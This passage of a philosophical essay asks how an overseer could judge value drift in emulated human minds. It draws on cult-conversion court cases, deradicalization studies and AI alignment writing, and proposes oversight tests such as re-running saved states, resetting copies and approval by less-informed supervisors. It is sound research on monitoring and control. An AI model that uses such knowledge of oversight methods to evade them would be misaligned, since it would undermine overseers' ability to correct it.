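| Whose treatment | Later wish is to have treatment | Later wish is to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
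| A stranger's | 78% | 64% |
| A best friend's | 77% | 63% |
| The participant's own | 59% | 54% |

Most people sided with the later self in every case. This conflicts with the usual view in law and medical ethics, which favours what the patient wanted while still able to weigh up the decision. But people were less willing to let a later self overrule earlier wishes when judging their own case than when judging a friend's or stranger's. About half thought their future self with dementia would still be their true self, compared with 59% to 75% of those judging somebody else.

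Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own reasons directly and can see that the future patient has lost touch with those reasons, but have to guess at anyone else's. Participants answered almost the same way for best friends as for strangers, so knowing someone well makes little difference. A simpler explanation is that participants deciding about their own future are the earlier self, so by resisting the later wish they are defending the values they have now.

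Something similar may happen with human imitations. If an overseer asks the original person whether to keep trusting a copy whose values have changed, that person is in the position of the participants who judged themselves, and will probably be stricter than an overseer with no stake in the old values. That doesn't make them wrong, but it means the choice of whom to ask could decide a close case.

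The comparison with conversion is loose, though, because the patient in the story no longer recognises most of the family and struggles to retain new information, while a convert can usually remember the old life and argue about it. The story also made the patient cheerful if they later wanted treatment and depressed if they refused it, so some participants may have been responding to the cheerfulness. A thirty-second film is also a poor substitute for forty years, during which the person's friends and family would have changed too.

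### From survey answers to conversions

Unlike converts, the participants in the choice-blindness experiments didn't know that they had changed, so they were approving of an answer rather than a change. Strandberg and colleagues explained the trick only after the last survey, and their figures therefore can't show which answer people would have kept once they knew where the new one came from. If most people dropped the new opinion on learning that it came from a tablet, John Christman's test of whether a person would disown a value in light of its history would look more useful. The test would look doubtful if most people kept the opinion and were glad to have it.

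The size of the change also matters, and people could approve of a deep change either more or less often than they approved of the small ones in these experiments. The experimenters altered answers to particular survey questions and left the rest of the person's outlook alone. People were better at catching changes to views they held strongly, so this kind of trick probably couldn't turn a devoted mother against her children. But a participant with a few altered answers still has other convictions that might lead them back to the original view, whereas a convert may have few of those left. None of the experiments measured how often people approve of a deep corruption of their values, so the 90% used in the earlier calculation is still an assumption.

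The researchers also had no independent measure of whether a change was good. This limits the evidence on outsiders more than the evidence on people judging themselves. A slip of paper stuck to the back of a clipboard has no bearing on whether surveillance is wrong, so an opinion that depends on the slip is poorly founded whatever the truth about surveillance. But a woman who hates racism and so sees a man's better nature in his giving it up is judging by her values and is also right. An overseer who doubts an imitation's approval should therefore look for causes that had nothing to do with the question. To assess outsiders' judgments, the overseer has to ask whether their values are good, which can't be settled by experiments on true selves.

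## Evidence from conversion, radicalization and the courts

Outside the laboratory, families, psychiatrists and judges have had to decide whether something went wrong when a person acquired new values. The best-documented dispute concerns the new religious movements that spread in the West during the 1970s. Many parents believed that groups such as the Hare Krishna movement and Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church had brainwashed their adult children. If the parents could have shown this without relying on their dislike of the new faith, it would have strongly supported process legitimacy.

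Many outsiders disliked these groups before they knew much about them. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana, which gave people good reason to worry about some groups. Two months later, a survey asked residents of Washington, DC, about a list of religious movements, one of which didn't exist. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) reports that one in ten respondents claimed to have heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter disapproved of it.

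### Who joined after a workshop

Barker began studying the Unification Church after a member complained to her that a sociologist was about to lecture on it using only press reports and one unhappy former member. Barker (2011) explains in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that she insisted on independent funding and a full list of British members, so that she could select interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

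She also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential workshops near London in 1979, where the brainwashing supposedly happened. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a 1984 review of her book in The Spectator, 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible", and notes that an American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

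This is strong evidence against the claim that a workshop could convert almost anybody. It also suggests that many parents who paid to have a child "rescued" would have got the child back by waiting.

But a process can be illegitimate even if it usually fails, just as a fraudulent e-mail is still a fraud if it fools only 4% of its readers. Some critics of the movement thought 4% was remarkably high, since only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies answered his call to come forward, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. The comparison is loose, because people who sign up for a residential workshop are probably more interested to begin with than people who go to a rally for an evening.

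Everyone at a workshop got much the same treatment, so the difference between those who joined and those who didn't must lie partly in what they brought with them. This gives some support to continuity, since a convert's earlier commitments may help explain why the message appealed to them. But Barker's 1986 review found little evidence from psychological tests that converts were abnormally weak or disturbed. She doubted that either complete outside control or completely free choice could explain why people joined.

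Her figures may also understate how well recruitment worked elsewhere. Most of the recruits in the best-known American disputes had gone through the church's camp at Boonville, California, where the methods were more systematic and seem to have worked better.

### What remains of the case for coercive persuasion

The idea of brainwashing came largely from research on prisoners of the Chinese Communists in the 1950s. Later writers preferred the term "coercive persuasion", meaning the use of isolation, exhaustion, group pressure and guilt to make people give up their old beliefs and depend on the group for new ones. *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) applies the idea most fully to modern groups, covering psychotherapy cults and commercial self-improvement courses as well as religions. That breadth is a point in its favour,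 because a test that can also condemn therapists is less likely to be a disguised dislike of unusual religions. The American Psychological Association, which had set up the task force, declined to accept the report in 1987, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

In a more careful version of the theory, coercive persuasion mainly keeps members in, whatever first attracted them. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in the 1990s that researchers should look at how hard a group makes it to leave. One man who went to a week-long workshop at Barrytown, New York, recalled that when he insisted on going home, his hosts promised to call a taxi but never did. He said his backpack went missing after he called one himself.

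An observer can see what is wrong with this without any opinion about Moon's theology. It is also the kind of evidence needed to apply Ammann's second mark of legitimacy, which is whether the person can slow or stop the process. In Britain, however, leaving can't have been very hard for most people, since more than half of Barker's converts had left within two years. The theory might still be true of the minority who stayed.

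### Deprogramming and the Katz case

From the early 1970s, some parents hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped converts and held them until they renounced their new faith. Deprogrammers claimed success rates of 75% to 85%. In a 1984 survey of 94 parents, most of whom were already worried about cults, the convert returned to the group, at least for a time, after 37% of the forced deprogrammings. Barker found that those who returned were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

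Deprogramming, considered apart from its results, was worse than most of what the parents complained about. They objected to isolation and pressure at the workshops, then paid to have the converts locked in and subjected to more of both. This suggests that many of them were judging the process by its result. A parent could reply that doctors may restrain a delirious patient, but that comparison holds only if the convert's mind is disabled, which someone would have to establish.

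Some parents asked judges for conservatorships over their adult children. A conservatorship puts one adult in charge of another, typically because of old age or illness. In March 1977, a San Francisco judge gave parents temporary conservatorships over five members of the Unification Church, all over 21. California law then allowed this for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons".

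The evidence took more than two weeks to hear, and much of it was about whether the converts were still the people they had been. One father said that his daughter, once curious about politics and ready to criticize, had become childlike and artificially cheerful, and that even her voice was higher. The parents' psychiatrist interviewed each convert for a little over an hour. He described fixed smiles, short attention spans and answers that seemed to come from a limited set, though he found no standard mental illness in the daughter. A psychologist thought the converts' drawings looked like those of former prisoners of war. The converts' own experts examined them, found none of these signs, and said the converts' experiences were usual for people devoted to a religion.

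The trial judge said that he had been able to see a parent's love for a child, and that "I don't even have to go beyond that". He did not say which facts he believed. This is the weakest form of outside judgment, because it rests on sympathy with one side and makes no finding about the process or its effects.

The California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) set aside the orders for the two converts who were still contesting them. It gave three main reasons:

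- The "artful or designing persons" test was too vague for the world of ideas. A court can measure how much money a swindler has taken, but there is no agreed religious truth against which to measure a deception about faith, and advertisers expose everybody to artful persuasion.
- To decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had caused a change, a court would have to question the faith itself.
- The state could treat adults for such a condition against their will only if they were "gravely disabled", which meant unable to provide themselves with food, clothing or shelter.

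The second reason follows from *United States v. Ballard*, a 1944 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a jury may not decide whether a religious doctrine is true. If juries could, a hostile one might convict people for believing in the miracles of the New Testament.

In practice, *Katz* lets the convert's own view prevail as long as the convert can manage daily life. This standard is weaker than reflective endorsement because nobody checks how carefully the convert has thought. The court also left room for a basic test of how the conversion happened, saying that the parents should have sought criminal charges if there had been duress or physical restraint.

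The cases of the other three converts are a problem for anyone who relies on approval. All five converts had testified that they wanted to stay in the church, but within three weeks of the judge's order, these three had signed papers accepting their parents' control. The lawyers for one of them could not find out whether she had signed freely, and the parents had allegedly used deprogrammers in defiance of the appeal court. The three had approved of the church while they lived with its members and of their parents' plan while they lived with their parents, and either approval could have been sincere.

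### The Molko case

Two former members of the church brought a different kind of claim. In January 1979, two strangers at a San Francisco bus stop invited David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night he went with the group to Boonville, where exercises, lectures and discussions filled the day and someone accompanied him even to the bathroom. He twice said he wanted to go back to the city, and each time the group persuaded him to stay. On the twelfth day, a member told him he was with the Unification Church. He was angry but stayed, and later gave the church $6,000 and formally joined. Tracy Leal, aged 19, had a similar experience. She asked her hosts directly whether they were "Moonies", and they didn't tell her the truth until 22 days after meeting her.

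Deprogrammers hired by their parents later abducted Molko and Leal, who then left the church and sued it for fraud. The church admitted, for the sake of argument, that its recruiters had lied, but said Molko and Leal knew the truth by the time they joined. They answered that by then coercive persuasion had made them unable to refuse.

In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), six of the seven judges of the Supreme Court of California allowed the fraud claims to go to trial. They distinguished the church's beliefs, which no court may judge, from its practice of hiding its identity, conduct that the law can regulate. They compared Molko with a novice entering a monastery, who also submits to a strict and powerful influence but does so knowingly. The majority also pointed out that in *Katz* the parents wanted to override the beliefs of people who still held them, whereas Molko and Leal spoke for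 themselves and agreed that their former faith had been sincere.

This is a narrow form of process legitimacy, and it meets the requirement of not depending on the result. Anyone can check whether a recruiter said "no" when the truth was "yes", whatever they think of Moon. The same rule would apply to a political party or charity that hid its name.

Carl Anderson, the judge who dissented on the fraud claims, thought the majority's ruling would still make a jury decide the forbidden question of whether brainwashing or genuine conversion had kept Molko in the church, since the lie about the church's name had ended before he joined. Anderson argued that the supposed signs of brainwashing, such as isolation, hard work, guilt and distance from one's family, are also ordinary in convents and monasteries. He added that a deceived person can still adopt the resulting beliefs as their own after learning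 the truth. Molko seemed able to do this, since he had kept doubting that Moon was the Messiah and had once threatened to hit a member who was following him.

Anderson relies on a form of reflective endorsement, and he seems right that the wider question is much harder to answer neutrally. The majority did not answer it either, saying only that experts disagreed about brainwashing and that a jury should hear the evidence. But Anderson gives too little weight to the lie. Because of it, Molko stayed long enough to make friends in a place he might otherwise never have entered, and those friends then helped him decide how much the lie mattered.

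There is also a bias in who gets to complain. Molko and Leal sued after deprogrammers had changed their minds. A convert who stayed in the church for life, after hearing exactly the same lies, would have had no wish to sue. (The court also let the church pursue a civil rights claim against one of the deprogrammers, so it did not treat their methods as beyond question.)

Some of the limits in these cases apply only to the state. Leal claimed that the church had in effect imprisoned her, because she came to believe that her family would be damned if she left. The court rejected this claim, holding that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech. A private person deciding whether to trust a convert can still treat such a threat as evidence of pressure.

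### How former members tell the story

Former members know the group from inside and no longer have to defend it, but their accounts depend heavily on how they left. In her 1986 review, Barker cites several studies in which people who had left on their own condemned the movement much less than people who had been deprogrammed. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left controversial groups voluntarily. About two-thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and only 9% felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them.

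Lewis (1986), in *Reconstructing the “Cult” Experience*, found that people who had more contact with anti-cult organizations after leaving tended to describe their old group more negatively. According to Barker, accounts of both joining and leaving also become more selective over time.

The choice of witnesses can therefore determine the conclusion in advance. In *Cult Awareness Groups and NRM Scholars*, Langone (2005) compares an influential early survey by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague with a later one of his own.

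| | Conway, Siegelman and colleague | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Former members surveyed | 426 | 301 |
| Groups they had belonged to | 48 | 101 |
| Had gone through deprogramming | 70% | 13% |
| Had belonged to the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |

Deprogrammers had taught most of the people in the first survey to see their time in "cults" as brainwashing. Their stories might still be accurate. Parents may have hired deprogrammers in the worst cases, and members whom a group treated mildly may have found it easier to walk out. Comparing deprogrammed members with those who left on their own can't show whether deprogramming or worse treatment explains the difference in their stories, because nobody assigned members to the two groups at random. The psychiatric study *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* has a similar problem. It compared 50 current and former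 members and found none legally insane, but all of them had contacted the researchers about deprogramming.

Audiences also influence testimony. Barker describes a meeting of FAIR, a British organization for worried relatives, at which four former members explained how they had joined and left. The relatives pressed the speakers to say the groups had manipulated them. The speakers replied that the ideas and the members' enthusiasm had attracted them, and that they had later become disillusioned or wanted to move on. A woman stood up and shouted, "We don't want to hear this."

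This evidence is a reason to trust both later endorsement and outside judgment less. A former member's regret comes from a person who has changed again, and the outsiders who rely on that regret may have helped to produce it. The parts of an account that someone else can check, such as whether the recruiters gave a false name or how many hours people slept, are more reliable.

Forcible deprogramming later became rare in the West. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how it was replaced by voluntary meetings, in which counsellors try to work within the values of the convert's group. Leaving after such a conversation is better evidence of moral growth than leaving after three days held in a motel room, because the person could have walked out and the argument starts from things they already accept. Such a change is close to what Charles Taylor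 means by correcting a fault.

### Sudden changes that people still value years later

For *Quantum Change* (2001), the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca interviewed 55 people who said that they had changed deeply and suddenly, often within minutes or hours. The study did not start from a suspicious group, and many of the participants had answered a newspaper article about the research. The participants ranked their current values and, from memory, their values before the change. On average, the men ranked wealth first before the change and spirituality first afterwards. About ten years after the interviews, C'de Baca and a colleague reached 30 of the 55 again and found that the changes had generally lasted.

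The study shows that values can change very fast and still be stable, which helps with one worry about the engineer's imitation. Many of these people did well by Jonathan Edwards's standard of perseverance. The study provides much less evidence about whether they had improved. People whose sudden change had faded or ended in disaster had little reason to answer the newspaper article, and the 25 who were missing from the follow-up may have fared worse. The participants also described their old values from memory, and converts tend to describe their former lives harshly. A man who now puts spirituality first may remember himself as greedier than he was. His wife's opinion, or a diary from the year before the change, would have been a useful check.

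### Radicalization and programmes that try to reverse it

Almost everyone agrees that extremist violence is bad, but outsiders can still have trouble telling whose values have changed, because extreme opinions and violence often occur separately. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study political violence, point out that most people with radical opinions never take part in terrorism, and that some people join violent groups for friends, status or excitement before they care much about the cause. Outsiders will therefore miss most changes of values if they look only at conduct, and will suspect many harmless people if they look only at opinions.

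Programmes for convicted extremists face the same choice. *Deradicalization* means a person gives up extreme beliefs, and *disengagement* means they stop taking part in violence, whatever they believe. Reoffending is the usual measure of success because officials can count it. Thomas Renard reported in 2020 that fewer than 5% of the jihadist convicts he studied in Belgium had returned to terrorism. Such a low rate is reassuring, but it makes programmes hard to evaluate. If only 5 in 100 released prisoners would reoffend without any help, a programme that had no effect would still have a 95% success rate.

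Some of the best evidence on beliefs comes from Sri Lanka, where the government put thousands of former Tamil Tigers through rehabilitation after the civil war ended in 2009. David Webber and colleagues reported in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018) that support for violent struggle fell more among detainees who received the full programme than among those who received a minimal version. After release, former detainees were also less extreme than other Tamils in the same communities. These comparisons make the study stronger evidence than a count of satisfied graduates. But detainees were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and they may have given the answers they thought their guards wanted. Defeat in the war may also have changed their views.

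Usman Khan's case shows most clearly that a person's professed approval of a change is weak evidence of moral growth. Khan had served a sentence for a terrorism offence and taken part in rehabilitation programmes. One of them, an educational scheme called Learning Together, had presented him as an example of its success. In November 2019, he killed two people at one of its events in London. The people who ran the scheme knew him personally and wished him well, and they had seen him mostly in settings where it was easy to behave well.

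One such case doesn't show that programmes generally fail, and the low reoffending rates suggest that most released prisoners don't deceive the people around them so disastrously. The case does support Edwards's insistence on trials, in which the person has to give something up to behave well. A prison service can use reoffending figures to help decide how closely to watch somebody after release, but not to determine whether a man who has committed no further crimes has changed his values or is simply tired of prison.

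## Tests an overseer of human imitations could run

A prison service can't ask a man's younger self what he thinks of the prisoner's new opinions, or put him through the same sentence twice to see whether he comes out the same. If imitations were accurate enough to stand in for people, an overseer could do both. Saving, copying and re-running a mind would turn each of the four criteria into something the overseer can test:

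- For reflective endorsement, the overseer can rest a copy of the changed imitation, correct its factual mistakes and ask whether it still approves.
- For process legitimacy, the overseer can run the change again without the suspected cause.
- For continuity, the overseer can start the saved state and ask the earlier self what it thinks.
- For outside judgment, the overseer can put copies in staged situations and let a panel judge their conduct before anyone relies on it.

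All of these tests compare answers, and people's answers to moral questions vary even when their values stay the same. The overseer therefore needs to know how much variation is normal.

### How much moral answers vary anyway

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as their number of children and time spent waiting. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the details in a new order, so anyone who finished all five sessions faced each of the six ten times. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, typically about two days apart.

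On average, people gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Over 60 repeated choices, that is about 4 to 12 changed answers, which can be explained without a shift in values. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

An overseer could measure this variation for a particular imitation by putting the same questions to many copies of its saved state. Suppose those copies depart from their usual answer 10% of the time. A later version with the same values would give about 6 unusual answers out of 60. If the answers vary independently, that version would have about a 1.5% chance of giving 12 or more. An overseer who checked every day and treated 12 as an alarm would get about five false alarms a year, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with new questions before doing anything drastic.

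Counting changed answers can also miss a real change. Keswani and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each fact in each session. For 49 people, the answers to repeated choices were fairly steady but the weights changed a good deal, while for another 55 the answers varied but the weights were fairly steady. Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so some of the apparent change may be estimation error. An overseer could estimate the weights much more accurately by asking thousands of questions, each to a fresh copy so that boredom doesn't affect the answers.

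Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show whether they were getting tired or had worked out what they really cared about. The overseer of an imitation could let a copy rest and then ask it again. If the copy goes back to weighing all eight facts, tiredness probably caused the change.

The study lasted days and used hypothetical patients. It shows how large a difference must be to be worth investigating, but not how far a person's values might move in ten years.

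### Three signs of drift

Once a difference is too large to be noise, the overseer has to work out what kind of change it is. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) discusses a similar problem when it asks whether an institution run by AI systems as capable as humans could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The institution could store its goals as a mind, possibly an emulated human, and start that mind afresh whenever a hard question came up. But the mind would have to learn about the new situation before judging it, and learning might change its values. The paper suggests three signs that this has happened and a way to look for each.

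| Sign of drift | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| The better-informed copy wants things that plainly contradict values the original stated clearly | Let less-informed copies check its wishes against those values |
| A less-informed copy hears a short, faithful summary and is confident that the better-informed copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken | Let less-informed copies question the better-informed one, and have limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make them object |
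| The conclusion depends on the order in which a copy heard the arguments, or on something else the copies themselves think shouldn't matter | Start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions |

A slave trader who became an abolitionist could show these signs of change too. Finnveden and colleagues say that their methods would also suppress changes that come from reflection, which many people would want. An institution that feared drift enough could even stop its systems from doing philosophy.

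Dependence on order is the most useful of the three signs for an overseer who wants to allow growth, because it doesn't favour the old values. If a copy becomes an abolitionist only when it reads a certain pamphlet before lunch rather than after, something is wrong with how it reached that view, even though the view is right.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) contains similar ideas. It is an older proposal for an AI system that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky worries about *spread*, where what a person would want becomes unpredictable, and *muddle*, where their wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. A third worry is *distance*, the difficulty of explaining the later wish to the person as they are now. Distance makes it especially hard for an earlier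 self to judge a summary.

### Why a faithful summary is hard to write

If a surgeon's saved state from age twelve were told only that she now cuts open sleeping people with a knife, the girl might well be horrified, even though the statement is true. Finnveden and colleagues admit in a footnote that a good decision can easily sound terrible if the summary leaves out anything crucial. They think the test would need either a strict definition of "faithful", which they don't give, or less-informed copies that set a very high bar for deciding that the other copy is wrong.

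A strict definition might require the summary to include every fact that matters, but people with different values disagree about which facts those are. If a summary of a famine didn't mention that many of the dead were children, the judge would think it left out something crucial, whereas the imitation might treat this as a detail. Deciding between them means taking a side in the dispute that the summary was meant to help settle.

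Giving a copy of the judge a complete account of the imitation's reasons doesn't work either. The account might take most of twenty years to read, and a copy that read it all would no longer be the less-informed listener the test requires. It might also have picked up the imitation's fault, if there is one.

If a system searches through many accurate summaries for one that makes the saved state reject a change, finding one gives the overseer almost no evidence that the change is bad. Suppose the change is good and each summary has an independent 0.5% chance of misleading the saved state into rejecting it. A system that tries 1,000 summaries then has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

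A fairer test would have the changed imitation and a critic write summaries of equal length and correct each other's factual errors. The overseer could then start 100 copies of the saved state, give half of them the critic's summary first, and count how many accept the change.

This method is still biased against changes that take a long time to explain. Yudkowsky calls a wish "medium distance" if a person would need extended education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. A medieval doctor might need months of teaching before he agreed that bleeding his patients was harming them, and two pages would probably not persuade him. The overseer could let some copies of the saved state study for longer, with the critic present, and see whether they come to agree, but longer study would also make them more like the imitation they are judging.

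### Changing the order and changing the cause

The overseer can start many copies of the imitation from its saved state, give them the same books and experiences in different orders, and count how many end up with the new values. This tests whether the imitation is as sensitive to order as professional philosophers are.

This test only works if the changes between runs are irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) separates changes that leave a dilemma as it was from changes that add a cue, such as the narrator admitting to a pattern of bad behaviour. A model that changes its verdict after such an admission may be responding sensibly to new information. Similarly, if some copies of the judge meet a famine survivor and others don't, a difference between the copies doesn't show that anything went wrong.

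Copies could also reveal manipulation that nobody can see in a single life. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a subtler version of the paperclip advertisement. A brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone, who takes up making paperclips five years later. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. But beforehand the viewer wouldn't have cared which of many advertisements they saw, and nearly all the versions of them who saw a different one think that a life of making paperclips is a bad idea. An overseer who compared the versions could detect the influence without knowing how the advertisement worked.

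This relies on manipulation being rare. Christiano and colleagues also describe a case in which the majority is wrong. Suppose people slowly go mad in any air that differs slightly from what they are used to. If someone runs copies in a hundred different atmospheres, nearly all will go mad, and the one in ordinary air will look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues therefore presume that the average result is right, but allow an argument to override this presumption, such as "these are the conditions most like those in which people have always lived".

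The clerk is in the same position as the people breathing strange air. If ninety-nine copies check forms alone for thirty years and one copy has evenings off with friends, the overseer should give more attention to that one copy than to the others. So the overseer also needs re-runs that deliberately change the suspected cause. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that typically change people's values: physical condition, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An overseer could hold the information and arguments fixed, remove the exhaustion and the pressure, and see whether the change still happens.

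### Scores multiplied hour by hour

Re-running a whole change is expensive if it took decades, and some changes are so gradual that it isn't clear where to start. Christiano has separately suggested a way to keep track of gradual change, as part of a proposal for what a powerful AI system should aim at while people work out what they want. At short intervals, such as every hour, the person looks at who they became and estimates how much of their value was lost in the replacement of the old self by the new one. Losing nothing is 0% and losing everything is 100%. If the losses are *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on, the share that survives *n* steps is

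(1 − *l*₁) × (1 − *l*₂) × … × (1 − *l*ₙ).

The system's total score is this product multiplied by the person's verdict on how well things turned out. The person gives that verdict at the end, when they have become much wiser.

Christiano multiplies the scores because adding them would hide a disaster. If someone killed the person and put a robot accomplice in their place, that hour would score close to zero, but thousands of contented hours afterwards could outweigh it in a sum. In a product, one score near zero makes the whole result low. People could apply this test without a complete theory of human values, as long as they could notice when something had badly interfered with their thinking.

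An overseer could use the same product to track an imitation. Saved states would make the scoring more direct, because the earlier self could meet its successor instead of imagining it. But even very small hourly losses add up quickly, since a year has 8,760 hours. The last column below covers the 38 years that a fast imitation could live through in two weeks.

| Loss per hour | Share left after one year | Share left after 38 years |
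|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | Practically nothing |
| 0.01% | 42% | Practically nothing |
| 0.0012% | 90% | 2% |
| 0.00003% | 99.7% | 90% |

A loss of 0.1% an hour leaves almost nothing after a year, and keeping 90% for a year requires losses of about 0.0012% an hour. Nobody can judge their own values that finely. If an imitation loses 0.04% an hour but rounds its answers to the nearest tenth of a percent, it will report no loss all year, even though only 3% is left at the end. If it rounds up instead, its reports will imply that almost nothing is left, however small its actual losses are.

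The scale also can't record improvement. If a man loses half of what he valued through drinking and then recovers completely, the best score he can give the recovery is that nothing was lost, so the product stays at one half. The product would therefore be a poor measure of growth. It seems most useful to an overseer as an alarm for sudden large losses, which an imitation can report without being precise to five decimal places. Christiano expects multiplying the scores to have many problems, though he thinks the general direction is promising.

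### Judging one year at a time

Longer steps avoid some of the trouble with rounding. In a discussion of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, one participant described how someone in 2022 could avoid judging life in 2030, which may be too strange for them to understand. They would defer to the person of 2029 about whether 2030 looks good, after relying on the person of 2028 to check that 2029 was going well, and so on back to 2022. The participant called this "a bit scary", but no worse than how people already steer their lives from year to year.

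Christiano and colleagues make the same defence of a similar chain, in which each person picks the next one to trust, though they admit that small errors at each step could send it off course.

This is a fair point about people, who mostly change slowly and around friends who would speak up, but it is less reassuring about an imitation that works alone. Suppose the current self has a 1% chance each year of approving a corrupted successor, which would then be the one approving later changes. The chance of this happening at least once in 38 years is 32%, or 86% if the yearly chance is 5%.

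Saved states let the overseer compare distant years as well as neighbouring ones. It can start the 2022 version, describe the 2030 version to it, and let the 2026 version help explain anything unfamiliar. This would catch a slide like Gandhi's, in which each self accepts the next but the first would have refused the last. But the 2022 version will misunderstand more than the 2029 version would, so its objection is a reason to investigate and shouldn't automatically overrule the rest of the chain.

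### Returning to the saved state

An overseer could avoid judging a change by undoing it. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes groups of emulations that are willing to be deleted for the sake of their shared aims. The group would first test copies of a saved state thoroughly, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Each copy would then work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same state replaced it, so no copy would run long enough for its values to drift.

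Resetting a copy to a saved state works well for short tasks. On longer ones, a reset would erase everything the copy had learned, so Shulman suggests saving a new state once the copy has learned what the job requires. But the new state also preserves anything else that changed in the meantime. If a copy of the judge studies insurance law for five years and becomes contemptuous of claimants, every copy made from the new state will be contemptuous too. The overseer would therefore have to test each new saved state as carefully as the original.

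Finnveden and colleagues suggest finding the smallest change that gives a copy the skill it needs. They would also require this specialist to get its results approved by copies that spend much less time on the problem. These supervisors may not follow every step, but they can refuse a result that looks dangerous, and their values have had less time to drift.

Like a fixed limit, constant resetting prevents growth as well as corruption. Shulman notes that a government could use resetting to protect a liberal constitution or to staff a permanent totalitarian police force. An overseer might reasonably reset the copies that handle insurance claims while letting others think freely about ethics. The overseer should store a changed imitation instead of deleting it, since later evidence may show that the change was good.

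### An order for the tests

These ideas have a natural order, though no source sets out a complete procedure for deciding whether to trust an imitation whose values have changed. Finnveden and colleagues recommend starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if suspicion grows. It also makes sense to leave long conversations with the changed imitation until late, because they could change the people or copies doing the testing.

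1. Before the imitation starts work, save its state, record what it values in its own words, and measure how much its answers normally vary. An outside panel writes down what it would count as better or worse conduct.
2. Compare the later imitation with that record. If the difference is within normal variation, carry on.
3. If it isn't, pause the imitation and store it. Let a copy rest, correct its factual mistakes, and ask whether it still approves of its new values.
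4. Run the change again from the saved state, varying only details that shouldn't matter.
5. Run it again with the suspected cause removed or replaced.
6. Give copies of the saved state a summary from the changed imitation and one from a critic, and count how many accept the change.
7. Show the panel the results, along with the imitation's conduct in staged situations, and decide what to rely on it for.

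The results will often conflict. Yudkowsky's rule for such cases is to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and listen carefully for "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. An overseer could similarly heed a changed imitation's warning against an action before it is ready to follow the imitation's plans. If the results are too chaotic to interpret, Yudkowsky would have the system stop and call a programmer.

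The rule is biased toward leaving things alone, which it treats as safe. If an imitation of a planter concluded that he should free his slaves at once, waiting until we were sure would be terrible for the slaves. The overseer has to consider who would be harmed by waiting.

### Running the tests on the three cases

Suppose the overseer runs this procedure on the judge, the clerk and the engineer, using 100 copies for each test. The figures are invented and show how many copies end up with, keep or accept the whole change.

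| Test | Judge | Clerk | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed copies that keep the new values after a rest | 95 | 70 | 90 |
| Re-runs that reach the new values when only irrelevant details vary | 22 | Not run | 97 |
| Re-runs that reach them when the suspected cause is different | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Saved-state copies that accept the change after both summaries | 6 | 15 | 3 |

*Case 1, the judge.* The change would have passed easily if the overseer had only asked the rested copies. But in the re-runs, 100 copies read the same books in different orders, and only 22 concluded that the suffering of strangers doesn't matter. Suppose 20 of the 50 copies that read a particular sceptical book in their first year reached this conclusion, and 2 of the 50 that read it later did. Replacing the opponents, in case they had argued badly, made hardly any difference.

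This gives the overseer a new fact that should trouble the imitation by its own standards. The imitation can answer every argument about strangers, but it presumably agrees that whether they matter doesn't depend on when it read a book. It could reasonably reply that the 78 copies who still care may do so only because they read the sceptical book too late to take it seriously. The order of reading casts doubt on both conclusions, and the 78 to 22 split doesn't show which is right.

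The re-runs do undermine the claim that twenty years of careful thought *led* to indifference, since the same twenty years usually ended in other views. Without that claim, the overseer has little reason to let the imitation make decisions that affect strangers. The panel opposes it, 94 of the 100 copies of the judge reject the change, and a mistake could kill people. The overseer can keep the imitation in storage and publish its arguments for other people to examine.

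In Case 2, the clerk, the overseer shouldn't make 100 copies repeat the thirty years alone, because those years may have been miserable for the imitation and would be no better for the copies. It can learn most of what it needs by giving new copies the same forms along with company and proper rest. Only 12 of them want to give nearly everything away, so the loneliness and exhaustion probably caused most of the change. But when copies of the changed imitation get a long rest, 70 of them still want to, so exhaustion may have started the generosity without sustaining it.

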